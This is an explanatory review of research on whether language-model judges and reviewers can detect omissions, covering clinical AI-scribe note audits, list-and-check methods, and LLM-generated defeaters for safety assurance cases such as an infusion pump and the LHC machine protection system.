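No such program exists when the document could have expressed the missing fact in many ways. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested this case with clinical notes. Many doctors now use an AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. Companies often check these drafts with a "judge", a second language model that reads the transcript and the note and reports problems. In three published audits that the paper cites, omissions made up 54% to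 86% of the scribes' errors.

The researchers needed notes that they knew were complete, but all 98 clinician-written notes they audited differed from the transcript in some important way. So they had a model extract the facts from each transcript, repaired the notes to include those facts, and then made flawed copies with one change each. This produced 500 pairs, each with a flawed note and its "clean twin". The flawed note lacks a fact in 298 pairs and has an added or altered fact in the other 202. The consultations are acted, simulated or invented, so the notes don't describe real patients.

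Only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact from a note passed the checks. Most of the others failed because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. Anyone who plants omissions in a safety case would probably have the same trouble, since safety cases are long and repetitive too.

Fox and colleagues then built eight judges by combining three binary choices. Each judge either checked only that the transcript supported the note, or also checked that the note was complete. It either answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10. It ran either once, or eight times with the answers combined. All eight judges used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off.

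The first measure, paired discrimination, is the share of pairs in which the judge rates the flawed note below the clean version, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would score 0.5. One judge, for example, scored the flawed note lower in 27% of the omission pairs and gave both notes the same score in 63%, so its paired discrimination is 0.27 + (0.63 ÷ 2) = 0.585.

| Judge checks | Answer | Runs | Paired: added or altered | Paired: omitted | Flags notes with an omission | Flags clean notes |
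|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Support | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
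| Support and completeness | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

The judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered facts and 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. Unlike the Harry Potter lines, the altered facts were plausible, such as a wrong dose, so conspicuous additions don't explain the difference.

Even 0.63 overstates how well a judge would do in practice, where it sees one note and has no complete version to compare it with. The last two columns show the results for notes judged alone. The best of the scoring judges flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the perfect ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Two of the yes/no judges flagged about 40% of the notes with an omission, but also about a third of the perfect ones.

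A model from another company, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, showed the same pattern. With two of the eight designs, it scored 0.95 and 0.96 on added or altered facts but 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions. With one of those designs, it was also usable on single notes, detecting about 20% of omissions with about 2% false alarms. But Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off completely, so it isn't clear whether the model or the reasoning made the difference.

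*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar imbalance when models review an answer key. The keys come from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. The model sees a definition, an example sentence and a list that is supposed to contain every word with that meaning. Some lists are correct, some have two wrong words added and some are missing two correct words. The model has to say which words to remove and which to add.

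| Reviewer | Wrong words caught | Missing words recovered | Unsupported additions per correct list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 71% | 10% | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 86% | 15% | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 86% | 38% | 5.5 |

The largest model appears much better at finding missing words, but much of this improvement may come from guessing more, because it also proposed more than five additions for a typical list that needed none. Some of these additions may be real synonyms that WordNet lacks, in which case this count overstates the model's errors. A safety engineer who received five spurious operating conditions with every real one might soon stop reading them.

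Chen and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.1, which is newer than the 2024 Qwen2.5 models, this time using lists that can't be incomplete by accident. They gave the model fifteen words, a rule such as "contains a double letter", and a proposed list of the words that satisfy the rule. The model caught 94% of the extra words planted in the lists and recovered 64% of the missing words. But it also removed something from 64% of the correct lists and added something to 54%. Subtracting these false alarm rates leaves 30 percentage points for extra words and 9 for missing words, and the 9-point difference could be due to chance. The subtraction penalizes the model heavily, because any edit to a correct list counts as a false alarm while a success requires the right word, but it does so equally for both kinds of error.

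### Why a gap is hard to find

Fu and colleagues base their explanation on the transformer, the design behind most current language models. At each position in a text, a transformer's attention mechanism compares a "query" with a "key" for each piece of text available to it, and takes most of its information from the pieces whose keys match best. An inserted line has keys, but a deleted line leaves none in the edited copy, so the model has nothing to attend to at the gap.

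They tested the idea by putting a visible marker in the edited copy wherever a line was missing. With a marker that read "missing line", the average score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, and its score on code changes rose from 35.7% to 64.9%. Across three models the average gain was 41.9% of the original score. (The lower figure of 35.7% that Fu and colleagues give in their summary also includes a second marker, a row of underscores, which helped less.)

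This result fits the attention explanation but doesn't establish it. The marker also shows how many lines are missing and where, which is a large part of the answer, and it would also help a person comparing two long poems. A safety reviewer can't use it as a remedy, because only someone who already knows about the gap can mark it.

Chen and colleagues give a logical explanation that would apply to any reviewer, human or machine. A reviewer can challenge a wrong item just by looking at it, but has to think of a missing item before reporting it. Even a reviewer who could judge perfectly whether any given event is a hazard for a pump could not certify that the hazard list was complete unless she had checked every possible event or knew how many hazards there were. Rounds of review in which people only strike out mistakes therefore make a list more accurate without adding any of the missing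 items.

The logical explanation doesn't account for the poor scores on poems, where the model is given the complete original and doesn't need to think of what might be missing. The attention explanation is less relevant to WordNet, where there is no original to compare with. Clinical notes are in between, because the transcript contains the missing fact, but the judge still has to work out what belongs in the note and what is small talk or repetition. If that is the difficult part, it should help to have the judge list the facts the note should include before checking it.

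### Remedies that made little difference

Before turning to lists, Fox and colleagues tried the obvious remedies, including the three choices in the table of judges: telling the judge to check completeness, letting it give a score and running it eight times. Together, these three raised paired discrimination on omissions from 0.500 to 0.634, but the judge still could not reliably separate flawed notes from clean ones.

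The fourth was better wording. The researchers' company, Composo, sells evaluation tools, and the prompt for its own judge stated that omissions are not errors. Detection did not improve when the researchers deleted that statement, going from 16.4% to 13.1%, but adding an instruction to report clinically important omissions raised it to 25.6%. The false alarm rate was 12.1% with all three wordings, so the instruction was a real improvement, though the researchers consider any rate above 10% too high for practical use.

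For the fifth they used GEPA, a program that tries a prompt on examples, has a model read an account of the mistakes, rewrites the prompt, and keeps the rewrites that score better. One of the winning prompts beat the original by 5.2 percentage points of paired discrimination on the 20 consultations used to choose it, but did 2.3 points worse than the original on 47 new ones. Developers who tune a safety reviewer on a handful of old safety cases could easily mistake a similar gain for a real improvement.

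Letting a plain completeness judge reason at length before answering raised its paired discrimination on omissions from 0.570 to 0.670. The judges' near-chance results therefore reflect the low-cost settings that companies often use, rather than the best those models can do. But reasoning also improved the detection of added and altered facts, so omissions remained the hardest to detect.

### Listing the facts and checking each one

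The method that helped most replaces the question "Is anything missing?" with a series of questions about particular facts. In its fullest version it has five steps:

1. *List the facts.* A model (Claude Opus 5) reads the transcript and writes down the clinically important facts, about 39 per consultation. One of them might be that the patient is allergic to the antibiotic clindamycin. The model doesn't see the note, so the note's contents can't influence the list.
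2. *Audit the list.* Another model (GPT-5.5) removes duplicates and facts that the transcript doesn't support, which leaves about 38. It grades each remaining fact as critical, supporting or peripheral.
3. *Check each fact.* GPT-5.4 looks for each fact in the note and reports whether it is fully present, partly present or absent.
4. *Look again.* GPT-5.5 rechecks the facts reported as absent. This step changed about a quarter of those verdicts but made no measurable difference to which notes the system flagged.
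5. *Decide.* The system flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

Flagging a note when any critical fact was absent detected 20.6% of 131 notes with omissions. Flagging notes with a low share of facts present detected 7.6%, from the same verdicts and with the same 2.1% false alarm rate. The share works less well because one missing fact out of 38 lowers it by less than three percentage points, and clean notes don't reach 100% either. Clean notes averaged 95.3%, against 92.9% for notes with an omission.

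When the researchers gave an ordinary judge the list but still asked for a single score for the note, paired discrimination on omissions rose from 0.570 to 0.634. A simpler version of the method, with a separate verdict on each fact but no audit, reached 0.786. The list therefore accounts for about a third of the improvement, and the separate verdicts account for the rest.

On the main set of 293 notes with an omission and 112 clean ones, the five-step version detected 24.6% of all omissions and 39.7% of the critical ones. Its false alarm rate was 2.7%. It cost $0.45 per note, and each flag identifies the missing fact.

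The other version does everything in a single prompt. Without being told to try lists, GEPA wrote a prompt that instructed the judge to list the important facts in the transcript and look for each in the note. The prompt performed badly at first because GEPA tested it on a model without reasoning, which had nowhere to write the list. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.4 gave nearly all clean notes 10 out of 10, so the researchers flagged any note that scored below 10 in at least two of three runs. This detected 36.9% of omissions with 6.2% false alarms. Each run cost about $0.05 per note, but a flag is only a low score and doesn't identify what is missing.

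Both versions fail when the note still mentions the deleted fact elsewhere. In 57 of the 293 notes, the researchers deleted the main statement of a fact but left a restatement, usually under a different heading. For instance, they might delete a finding from the examination section but leave a reference to it in the doctor's conclusions. The five-step version flagged none of these 57 notes. The single prompt flagged four, or 7%, which is about the same as its false alarm rate.

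A safety case can be deficient even if a careful reader can still find the fact in it, though one could argue that such a note is not. For example, the system description of the pump mentions that a battery takes over when the mains supply fails, but no goal in the argument deals with battery power. A checker that searches the whole document for "battery" would report the condition as present, although nobody has argued that the pump is safe on battery power.

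The five-step version is poor at catching additions and alterations, because a note with an invented fact can still contain everything on the list. Its paired discrimination on these errors was 0.66, lower than that of any of the eight ordinary judges, so anyone who uses it needs a second judge for false statements. The single prompt, which also has the model check the note against the transcript, scored 0.98.

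A bigger worry is circularity, because the test was built from a list of facts in a transcript, and Claude Opus 5 listed the facts for both the test and the five-step method. A method so similar to the answer key ought to do well. Fox and colleagues reply that a crude list-based checker with different prompts, using facts listed by GPT-5.4, had about the same paired discrimination. This shows that the result doesn't depend on how one model identifies facts, but not that clinicians would regard the missing facts as failures. The researchers acknowledge that they have no independent labels for omissions. One author, a physician, did review ten notes on which the five-step method and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which verdict came from which, and agreed with the five-step method on all ten.

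Results were weaker on notes from three commercial scribes. At the original settings, the single prompt detected 85.1% of the notes with a confirmed omission but also flagged 44.2% of the notes in which an earlier check had found nothing. The researchers then used these same notes to choose a stricter cut-off, at which the prompt detected 32.2% with 5.2% false alarms. The best ordinary judge, at its original cut-off, detected 29.9% with 9.8% false alarms. The list still helped, mainly by reducing false alarms. The five-step version flagged 45 of the 87 notes with a confirmed omission, and in 34 of those it appeared to name the right fact.

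### How physicians compare

Fox and colleagues cite several studies of human reviewers, though they did not test any themselves. In one, physicians reviewing AI-written messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of the planted omissions. That is close to the 24.6% and 36.9% caught by the two list-based versions, but the models had the source document and the physicians didn't. In another study, clinicians who had the source found 50.4% of omissions, a figure Fox and colleagues consider optimistic. The tasks and texts differed, so these results don't show whether physicians or models are better.

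The physicians who reviewed messages caught factual errors and omissions at about the same rate. If this holds generally, people's experience with human reviewers will mislead them about models. A colleague who spots nearly every wrong number in a report has probably read it carefully and may well notice what is missing. But GPT-5.4 could tell an altered note from a clean one about nine times out of ten, while doing little better than chance on omissions. An engineer who tests a model by planting a few errors in an old safety case would therefore learn almost nothing about its ability to find missing conditions.

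### How many of the flags would be right

A detection rate and a false alarm rate don't tell a reviewer how much to trust a flag, because that also depends on how common omissions are. If *p* is the share of documents with an omission, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then:

share of flags that are right = (*p* × *d*) ÷ (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

Take the single prompt, with 36.9% detection and 6.2% false alarms, and give it 600 documents to review:

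| | One document in three has an omission | One in twenty has an omission |
|---|---|---|
| Documents with an omission | 200 | 30 |
| Correct flags (36.9% of these) | 73.8 | 11.1 |
| Complete documents | 400 | 570 |
| False flags (6.2% of these) | 24.8 | 35.3 |
| Share of flags that are right | 73.8 ÷ 98.6 = 75% | 11.1 ÷ 46.4 = 24% |

With the same model and settings, the share of correct flags is therefore three in four in one case and only one in four in the other. The lower figure is also uncertain because the false alarm rate comes from only 7 flags on 112 clean notes. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.1% to 12.3%, which would put the share of correct flags anywhere from 39% down to 14%.

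The absence of a flag is only weak evidence that nothing is missing. If one in three documents has an omission, one in four unflagged documents still has one.

For a long safety case, *p* may realistically be close to 1, since almost any such document leaves something out. A flag that doesn't name the omission would then nearly always be correct but almost never useful. This is a reason to prefer the five-step version despite its lower detection rate, since an engineer can investigate a named fact but can do little with a score of 9 out of 10. The relevant false alarm rate is then the share of *named conditions* that are spurious, which none of these experiments measures for a safety case.

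### Which kinds of gap these tests resemble

Most of these tests resemble an omission against a list. In the poetry test, the list is the original poem. In the clinical test, the model first has to extract the list from a conversation. In the GPT-5.1 test, the fifteen words and the rule fully determine the correct list. The WordNet test is more like an omission outside the documents, because the missing word isn't in the prompt and the model has to supply it from its own vocabulary, although the definition still determines which words belong.

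None of these deletions resembles an omission that has to be worked out from the design. A deleted allergy is still in the transcript, often stated explicitly. The pump's restart problem isn't stated anywhere, and a model could do well on all of these tests without being able to work it out.

Safety reviewers also often lack an equivalent of the transcript. A consultation is over by the time a doctor writes it up, and the transcript contains everything the doctor and patient said. No document records everything that could happen to a pump. The closest substitute is a regulator's checklist, and the list-and-check method looks most promising when used with one. A model could go through FDA's guidance item by item and report which items the manufacturer's argument doesn't address.

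Without a checklist, the model would have to write its own. It could read the pump's system description before seeing the argument, list the conditions in which the pump must be safe, and then check the argument for each. It would almost certainly list mains power and battery power, but it might miss "restart after the battery has run flat", as an analyst might when choosing the rows of an STPA table. If it did, it wouldn't check whether the argument covers that condition.

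## Comparisons of models' objections with lists written by experts

Some published safety cases include the defeaters their writers considered, which are doubts or counter-arguments against particular claims. Experimenters can use these as an answer key. They show a model a claim without its defeaters, ask for objections, and count how many of the experts' defeaters it produces. This is another kind of deletion test, but the model has no complete document to compare with, so it must think of the missing items itself.

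Suppose experts wrote four defeaters for the claim that the pump never gives two doses within eight minutes: the clock runs fast, the memory fails, the motor sticks on, or the nurse enters the wrong lockout. A model proposes six objections. Two of them fully match two of the experts' defeaters, and a third, "software errors could upset the lockout", partly matches the memory failure. Recall is 50% if only full matches count and 75% if the partial match also counts.

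The model's other three objections are not on the experts' list. One of them might be that the pump restarts with an empty memory. Even if it were the best objection anyone had raised, the score would be the same as if the model had missed it. A match score therefore measures how closely a model's objections agree with the experts', and the quality of its other objections has to be judged separately.

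### One argument about a particle accelerator

Most of these experiments use the same argument, about the machine protection system of the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator. The system monitors the beam for stray particles and dumps the beam before it can damage the machine. The argument is available online and has about 500 elements, including 105 potential defeaters.

One claim in it is that the interlock system will tell the dumping system within 100 microseconds that the beam has lost its permit to run. The experts attached four defeaters:

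- Damage to the beam loop interferes with the signal.
- The signal takes longer than 100 microseconds.
- A controller loses power, so the signal is not sent or received.
- A controller does not receive the warning within 70 microseconds of the monitors detecting a high beam loss.

The first three objections require no knowledge of accelerators. A damaged line or a loss of power could undermine almost any claim that a signal will arrive in time, and the objection about delay simply negates the claim. Only the fourth, the 70-microsecond limit, requires knowing how the system works. A model could therefore match three of the four objections and still be unable to find an omission that has to be derived from the design.

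### Results with GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo

In 2023, a position paper, *Supporting Assurance Case Development Using Generative AI*, proposed using generative AI to find defeaters. The main experiments followed within about a year. Of the experiments described below, those with a named model used OpenAI's GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo, both from 2023, so their results are weak evidence of what a current model could do.

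In the earliest test, reported in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases*, Khakzad Shahandashti, Sivakumar and colleagues (2023) asked the model 22 questions about eliminative argumentation, such as what types of defeater exist. Two researchers rated the answers from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (incorrect), and the average was 1.40. The model clearly knew the notation, but this doesn't show that it could think of an undercutting defeater for a particular system, such as a drug pump.

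CoDefeater, the 2024 study that told a model to act as an expert safety analyst, used the collider's argument and a case for a small drone. Human assessors compared the model's defeaters with the experts' and recorded a complete match, a partial match or no match. Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, say that the collider part covered 58 propositions and that the assessors recorded complete matches for more than half of all the defeaters. CoDefeater also reported feasible defeaters that the experts had not foreseen.

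In *Using GPT-4 Turbo To Automatically Identify Defeaters In Assurance Cases*, Khakzad Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo on eight fragments of the collider's argument and one from an air traffic control system. They removed the fragments' 20 expert defeaters and tried four prompts, which varied in whether they included an example of a defeater and background information about the system. Software compared the model's defeaters with the experts' by how similar the wording was, how many short runs of words they shared (the BLEU score), and how close they were in meaning (cosine similarity). Two assessors also rated whether each of the model's defeaters could reasonably have been on the experts' list.

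| Prompt | Wording (1 = identical) | BLEU (1 = identical) | Meaning (1 = identical) | Reasonability (1 = best, 5 = worst) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 4.72 |
| Example only | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 2.94 |
| Background only | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 4.00 |
| Example and background | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 3.89 |

The similarity scores are hard to interpret because sentences with almost the same wording can describe different hazards. Two of the experts' defeaters are worded almost identically but concern the failure of different magnets. Similarly, "the pump restarts after the mains fails" and "the pump restarts after the battery fails" differ by one word, but only the second describes a pump that has lost its record of the last dose.

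The reasonability ratings are more useful, although the two assessors agreed only moderately. With no example, the model's defeaters averaged close to "unreasonable". One example raised the average to "moderately reasonable". That example, a light that turns on unless the bulb is defective, shows the right format but may also bias the model toward defeaters about broken parts.

Adding background information to the example worsened the ratings from 2.94 to 3.89. This is discouraging for detecting omissions derivable from the design, since a reviewer needs a description of the system to find them. However, background information improved the ratings when there was no example, and nine fragments are too few to settle whether it helps.

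Viger, Murphy and colleagues (2024) relied less on the answer key. They used GPT-4 to generate 171 defeaters for parts of the collider's argument and of an argument for a car's adaptive cruise control. The developers of the two arguments confirmed 25% of these, or about 43, as reasonable doubts or real errors. This is better evidence than a match score because a valid objection can count even if nobody had written it down before. But the developers may not have been independent of the study, since five of its seven authors had also co-written the 2023 paper that presented the collider's argument.

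Most of the remaining 128 or so were not nonsense. In his later talk, Viger puts the share that were beyond repair, for example because they were irrelevant or incoherent, at about 5%. About 52% of the defeaters were concrete about all three things the researchers asked for, which were what is wrong, where in the argument it applies, and why it matters. The developers agreed with only a quarter of all the defeaters.

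In a user study from the same project, eight practitioners used the tool while developing assurance cases. They added about 32% of the model's defeaters to their cases and found the tool especially useful as a check after their own first pass.

### NASA's objections

Graydon and Lehman, who work on safety-critical avionics at NASA, found 14 works on language models and assurance arguments, six of which proposed generating defeaters. Eight of the 14 included some test of whether the method worked, but Graydon and Lehman conclude that none of them demonstrated it. They have doubts about how well people would supervise such a tool, and they also raise four objections that bear on the matching studies.

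**The model may have seen the answers.** The examples came from papers published before the models' training cut-off dates, so a model could reproduce an expert's defeater from memory. Khakzad Shahandashti and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They converted the diagrams into a textual format that GPT-4 Turbo had probably never seen, but this did not change the defeaters' content. The problem is worse for anyone repeating the tests today, because Viger and his colleagues have published all 171 defeaters with their assessments. A 2026 model may have trained on these as well as the argument.

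Graydon and Lehman describe the examples as small and drawn from academic papers, and point out that they omit much of what aviation standards for systems, software and electronics require. This criticism applies only partly to the collider's argument, which has about 500 elements and concerns a real machine. It applies more to the tests, because Khakzad Shahandashti and colleagues used only 18 of the argument's 105 defeaters and treated the fragments as isolated cases. A model given one fragment can't check whether another part of the argument already deals with its objection, or whether two parts rely on incompatible conditions.

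**Many published defeaters are ordinary failure conditions.** Graydon and Lehman give the example of power failure. A hazard analysis should find it before anyone writes the safety argument, so it isn't clear whether a search for defeaters adds anything to the hazard analysis. If it doesn't, the search should be compared with a good hazard analysis, which none of these studies did.

The 20 expert defeaters in the GPT-4 Turbo study support this objection. Nearly all describe a component, connection or signal that fails, arrives late or goes out of tolerance. Some, such as a loss of power, are operating conditions in the broad sense, but they are among the first that any analyst would consider. The clearest exception concerns an air traffic control claim that each aircraft in the airspace has a unique identifying code. The defeater is that an aircraft may arrive from elsewhere with a code already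 in use, which can happen when every part of the system is working. This is the same kind of problem as the pump in the air ambulance, and a test of missing operating conditions would need many more like it.

**A checklist might do as well.** If models learn common patterns of defeaters from their training data, human reviewers could use a checklist of those patterns instead of a model. For the collider's argument, a checklist of five phrases (no power, disconnected, damaged, too slow, out of tolerance) would lead an engineer to most of the experts' defeaters. It would be much cheaper than a language model and easier to audit. A fair experiment would give one group of engineers the checklist and another the model.

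Graydon and Lehman also mention studies in which the model failed to produce the "right number" of defeaters, and they ask what the right number is. It is unknown, for the same reason that we don't know how many operating conditions are missing from a real safety case.

### Defeaters that were not on the list

The models also proposed valid defeaters that the experts hadn't listed, and they can't have copied these from the answer key. This is the best reply to the objection about memory. The strongest evidence comes from the user study with eight practitioners, in which, according to Viger, about 30% of the defeaters came only from GPT-4 and about 23% only from people.

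If these percentages are shares of one combined list, people and the model both found the other 47%. For every 100 defeaters on the list, people would have found 70 and the model 77, and the capture-recapture formula gives:

estimated total = (70 × 77) ÷ 47 ≈ 115

That leaves about 15 that neither found. The estimate is probably too low, because a model trained on engineers' writing is likely to miss many of the same things they do. The two searches were also not clearly independent, since the practitioners used the model's output to develop their cases.

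The reply is effective against the claim that models can only repeat a published list, but less effective against the other objections. A defeater that is missing from the list may still be a standard failure condition that the model learned from hundreds of other systems. For example, "loss of power" would be a new defeater for any argument that omitted it. Finding it would be useful, but an engineer using a checklist would find it too.

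Judges who called a defeater "feasible" agreed only that it could happen, and those who called it "reasonable" agreed only that an expert might have raised it. A defeater can meet both criteria even if it is unimportant or the safety case already deals with it. The evidence would be stronger if a defeater made the engineers change the design, restrict the system's use or run another test. The practitioners added 32% of the defeaters to their cases, which is stronger evidence than the ratings but weaker than such a change.

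Viger gives a separate defence of using an unreliable model. A false defeater creates unnecessary doubt, which costs engineers some time but doesn't make the system more dangerous. A false claim that the system is safe creates unjustified confidence. This is a good reason to ask a model for objections rather than ask it whether a system is safe. But the defence applies only to false defeaters, not to defeaters that the model fails to produce.

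### Scoring defeaters automatically

If people reject most of a model's objections, a program that picks out the good ones would save them time. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2025), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, built one from the defeaters that Viger and his colleagues had generated. Two human reviewers had scored each part of a defeater (what, where and why) as 0 for absent or non-compliant, 1 for generic, or 2 for specific and reasonable. One defeater about the cruise control was that the effectiveness of its radar and machine learning system was uncertain. In one analysis, it scores 1 for "what", because the doubt is vague, 0 for "where", because it doesn't refer to a particular claim, and 2 for "why".

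The reviewers often disagreed. On the "why" part of the cruise control defeaters, they gave the same mark to 42 out of 75, or 56%. But both gave the top mark to most of them, so they would have agreed on about 57% by chance. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, is therefore slightly negative:

kappa = (observed − chance) ÷ (1 − chance) = (0.56 − 0.57) ÷ (1 − 0.57) ≈ −0.02

A kappa of 1 would be perfect agreement. The highest value for any part of either set was 0.44.

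Rohlinger and colleagues trained their classifiers mainly on defeaters that the reviewers had marked the same way and tested them on 92 others, most of which the reviewers had marked differently from one another. Their preferred classifier had an average F1 of 0.84 on the "what" and "why" parts. F1 here measures how well the classifier's marks match the reviewers', not how many of an argument's real weaknesses anyone found.

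Even as a measure of marking, 0.84 is inflated, because it appears to count a mark as correct if *either* reviewer gave it. Neither reviewer gave a 0 for "what" or "why" in the test set, so wherever they disagreed, one had given 1 and the other 2, and either mark would count as correct. The same classifier scored between 0.43 and 0.69 when compared with one reviewer at a time.

The classifier also gave the top mark to 169 of the 184 parts, while the reviewers gave it to 102 and 125. The simplest classifier in the study seems to have given every part the same mark. If a program always answers 2, and a reviewer gave a 2 to a share *p* of the parts, the program's recall is *p* and its precision, weighted by how common each mark is, is *p*². The simple classifier's published figures fit this pattern in all eight comparisons with a single reviewer. In one, recall is 0.80 and precision is 0.64.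 Yet its average score against both reviewers was 0.83, almost the same as the preferred classifier's 0.84. The preferred classifier's score is therefore very little evidence that the method can tell a good defeater from a poor one.

Rohlinger and colleagues also report that the classifier agreed with each reviewer more than the reviewers agreed with each other. But the researchers chose most of the test defeaters because the reviewers disagreed about them, which makes agreement between the reviewers look unusually low.

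### Why better sorting does not find more

Suppose somebody built a perfect classifier. The pump's argument lacks ten operating conditions, and a model proposes 40 objections, six of which each name a different one of them. The classifier discards the other 34. The share of objections worth reading rises from 15% to 100%, which would be a great relief to the engineer. But recall is still 60%, because the classifier never received the other four conditions. In general:

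recall after sorting = recall before sorting × share of good objections kept

The last term can't be more than 1, so sorting can lower recall but never raise it. If the classifier discarded one of the six good objections, recall would fall to 50%.

Sorting could still help indirectly. An engineer who can't read 400 objections could have a model propose that many, then read only the 40 ranked highest. The larger set might include the restart after the battery has died. The improvement would come from the extra proposals, though, and measuring it would still require a list of the conditions that are actually missing.

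A classifier may also discard the objections that a safety reviewer most needs. Rohlinger and colleagues define a defeater's relevance partly by how similar its text is to the argument's. An objection about air ambulances has little in common with an argument about a pump beside a hospital bed. Their program also gives a 0 for "where" if the defeater doesn't refer to a particular element of the argument, but a missing condition may not belong to any existing element. Their novelty measure favors defeaters that differ from known ones. The classifier might keep the air ambulance objection, depending on how it weighs relevance and novelty, but the study didn't test it on defeaters about missing conditions.

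### Writing the condition on a card

*Defeater Cards* instead proposes a form for describing each defeater more fully. Gohar and colleagues reviewed 46 papers, derived 16 requirements for documenting a defeater, and turned them into six questions: what, why, who, when, where and how. Two of these directly concern operating conditions. "When" covers the event that triggers the defeater and the phase in which it matters, and "where" covers the affected component and the operational context.

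They designed the form partly because several published defeaters are too general to be useful, amounting to "Unless it doesn't work." A reviewer who has to fill in a trigger and a context can't easily submit such a vague objection. The pump's restart would fit the form well. The trigger would be the return of mains power after the battery has run flat, and the context would be a patient who has had a dose within the last eight minutes.

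One example card describes a drone that uses several sensors to avoid other aircraft. The safety argument assumes that combining the sensors makes detection more reliable, but in glare near the horizon or partial cloud the sensors can disagree, and the drone switches between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it. Safety arguments can omit conditions like these. According to the card, engineers discovered the problem by analysing simulated trials and confirmed it in test flights over the Arizona desert. The other example card, about a circuit made of DNA, describes tolerances that assumed idealized conditions and is based on drift observed in the laboratory. Both cards record problems that tests had already revealed.

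A card only records a condition that somebody has already thought of, but a collection of cards might help to find others. Gohar and colleagues have published twelve more cards from seven systems and hope that engineers will reuse them. An engineer could sort a pump's cards by phase and notice that none of them concerns recovery from a power failure, provided that recovery is on the list of phases. The collection could also serve as the checklist that Graydon and Lehman suggest giving to people, or a model could check an argument against it. But Gohar and colleagues haven't yet tested the cards with users, and they warn that a team could make a weak safety case look thoroughly challenged by choosing which defeaters to record.

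## Expert ratings of models that review whole safety arguments

The experiments on defeaters mostly gave a model one claim or fragment at a time, but a regulator's reviewer has to judge the whole argument. Yu and colleagues gave four models whole GSN arguments and had a human assessor rate the reviews.

### Four arguments and 960 reviews

The arguments come from research papers. Four concern a system that keeps a car in its lane (76 elements), the trajectory prediction part of Baidu's Apollo self-driving software (38), a generic patient-controlled painkiller pump (27) and the security of a messaging server (24). A fifth, apparently the one for a highly automated car, served as a worked example. The researchers gave the models each argument as structured prose.

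The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all released between May 2024 and May 2025. Each review covered one of the four steps in the GSN standard, from comprehension to criticism, and used one of three prompts:

- The *plain* prompt explains GSN, describes the review step in a sentence or two, and asks for a score from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (totally incorrect), with reasons.
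- The *step-by-step* prompt adds detailed instructions for finding and reporting problems.
- The *worked-example* prompt also includes the fifth argument and a person's review of it.

Four arguments, four review steps, three prompts, four models and five runs make 960 reviews.

The step-by-step instructions have the model fill in a kind of form for each problem:

1. *Issue:* the label and text of the GSN element concerned.
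2. *Description:* what is wrong with that element and why.
3. *Suggestion:* a possible fix.

For the criticism step, the model also lists defeaters, each with the label of the element it would defeat. This format suits faults in existing elements. A missing condition has no label, so the model could only list it under a related element, such as the strategy of arguing over each hazard. The instructions don't include looking for an environment, mode or phase that the argument omits. The closest is an instruction to consider how far the arguments "cover the conclusion".

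### More detail, but little more accuracy

The assessor rated every review on three scales, each from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). *Informativeness* is how concretely the review explains its findings and suggestions. *Coherence* is how free it is of hallucinations, which are false or nonsensical statements that a model presents as fact. *Usefulness* is how much it would help the argument's developer. Averaged over the four models and four review steps, the published ratings are:

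| Prompt | Informativeness | Coherence | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3.2 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Step-by-step | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Worked-example | 1.4 | 2.3 | 3.1 |

The large gain in informativeness is unsurprising, because the instructions require a description and a suggestion for every issue, and including these raises the rating. Coherence improved much less, and usefulness reached only the middle of the scale.

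Yu and colleagues conclude that the worked-example prompt is the best of the three, but its overall average is almost the same as the step-by-step prompt's (2.29 and 2.28). The example helped DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini slightly, made GPT-4o worse and left GPT-4.1 unchanged. DeepSeek-R1 had the best overall average with every prompt.

The models were most useful for checking the argument's form. With the step-by-step prompt, usefulness ratings averaged 2.2 for that step and between 3.2 and 3.4 for the other three (lower is better). But simpler software can do some of this checking.

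The models were least useful at judging whether the author had explained enough. Their reviews often described documents cited in the argument as vague, although the models had not received those documents. The same problem would affect a search for operating conditions, because many of them appear only in the test reports cited in an argument. A model given only the argument can't distinguish a condition that nobody tested from one that the manufacturer tested and described in a separate report.

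### The pump's unsupported goal

In the pump argument, goal G3 reads "'Overinfusion' is mitigated" and has nothing beneath it, the same fault as in goal G2 of the invented pump fragment. DeepSeek-R1 reported that G3 had no supporting evidence or argument and suggested adding test results, hazard analysis reports or clinical validation data.

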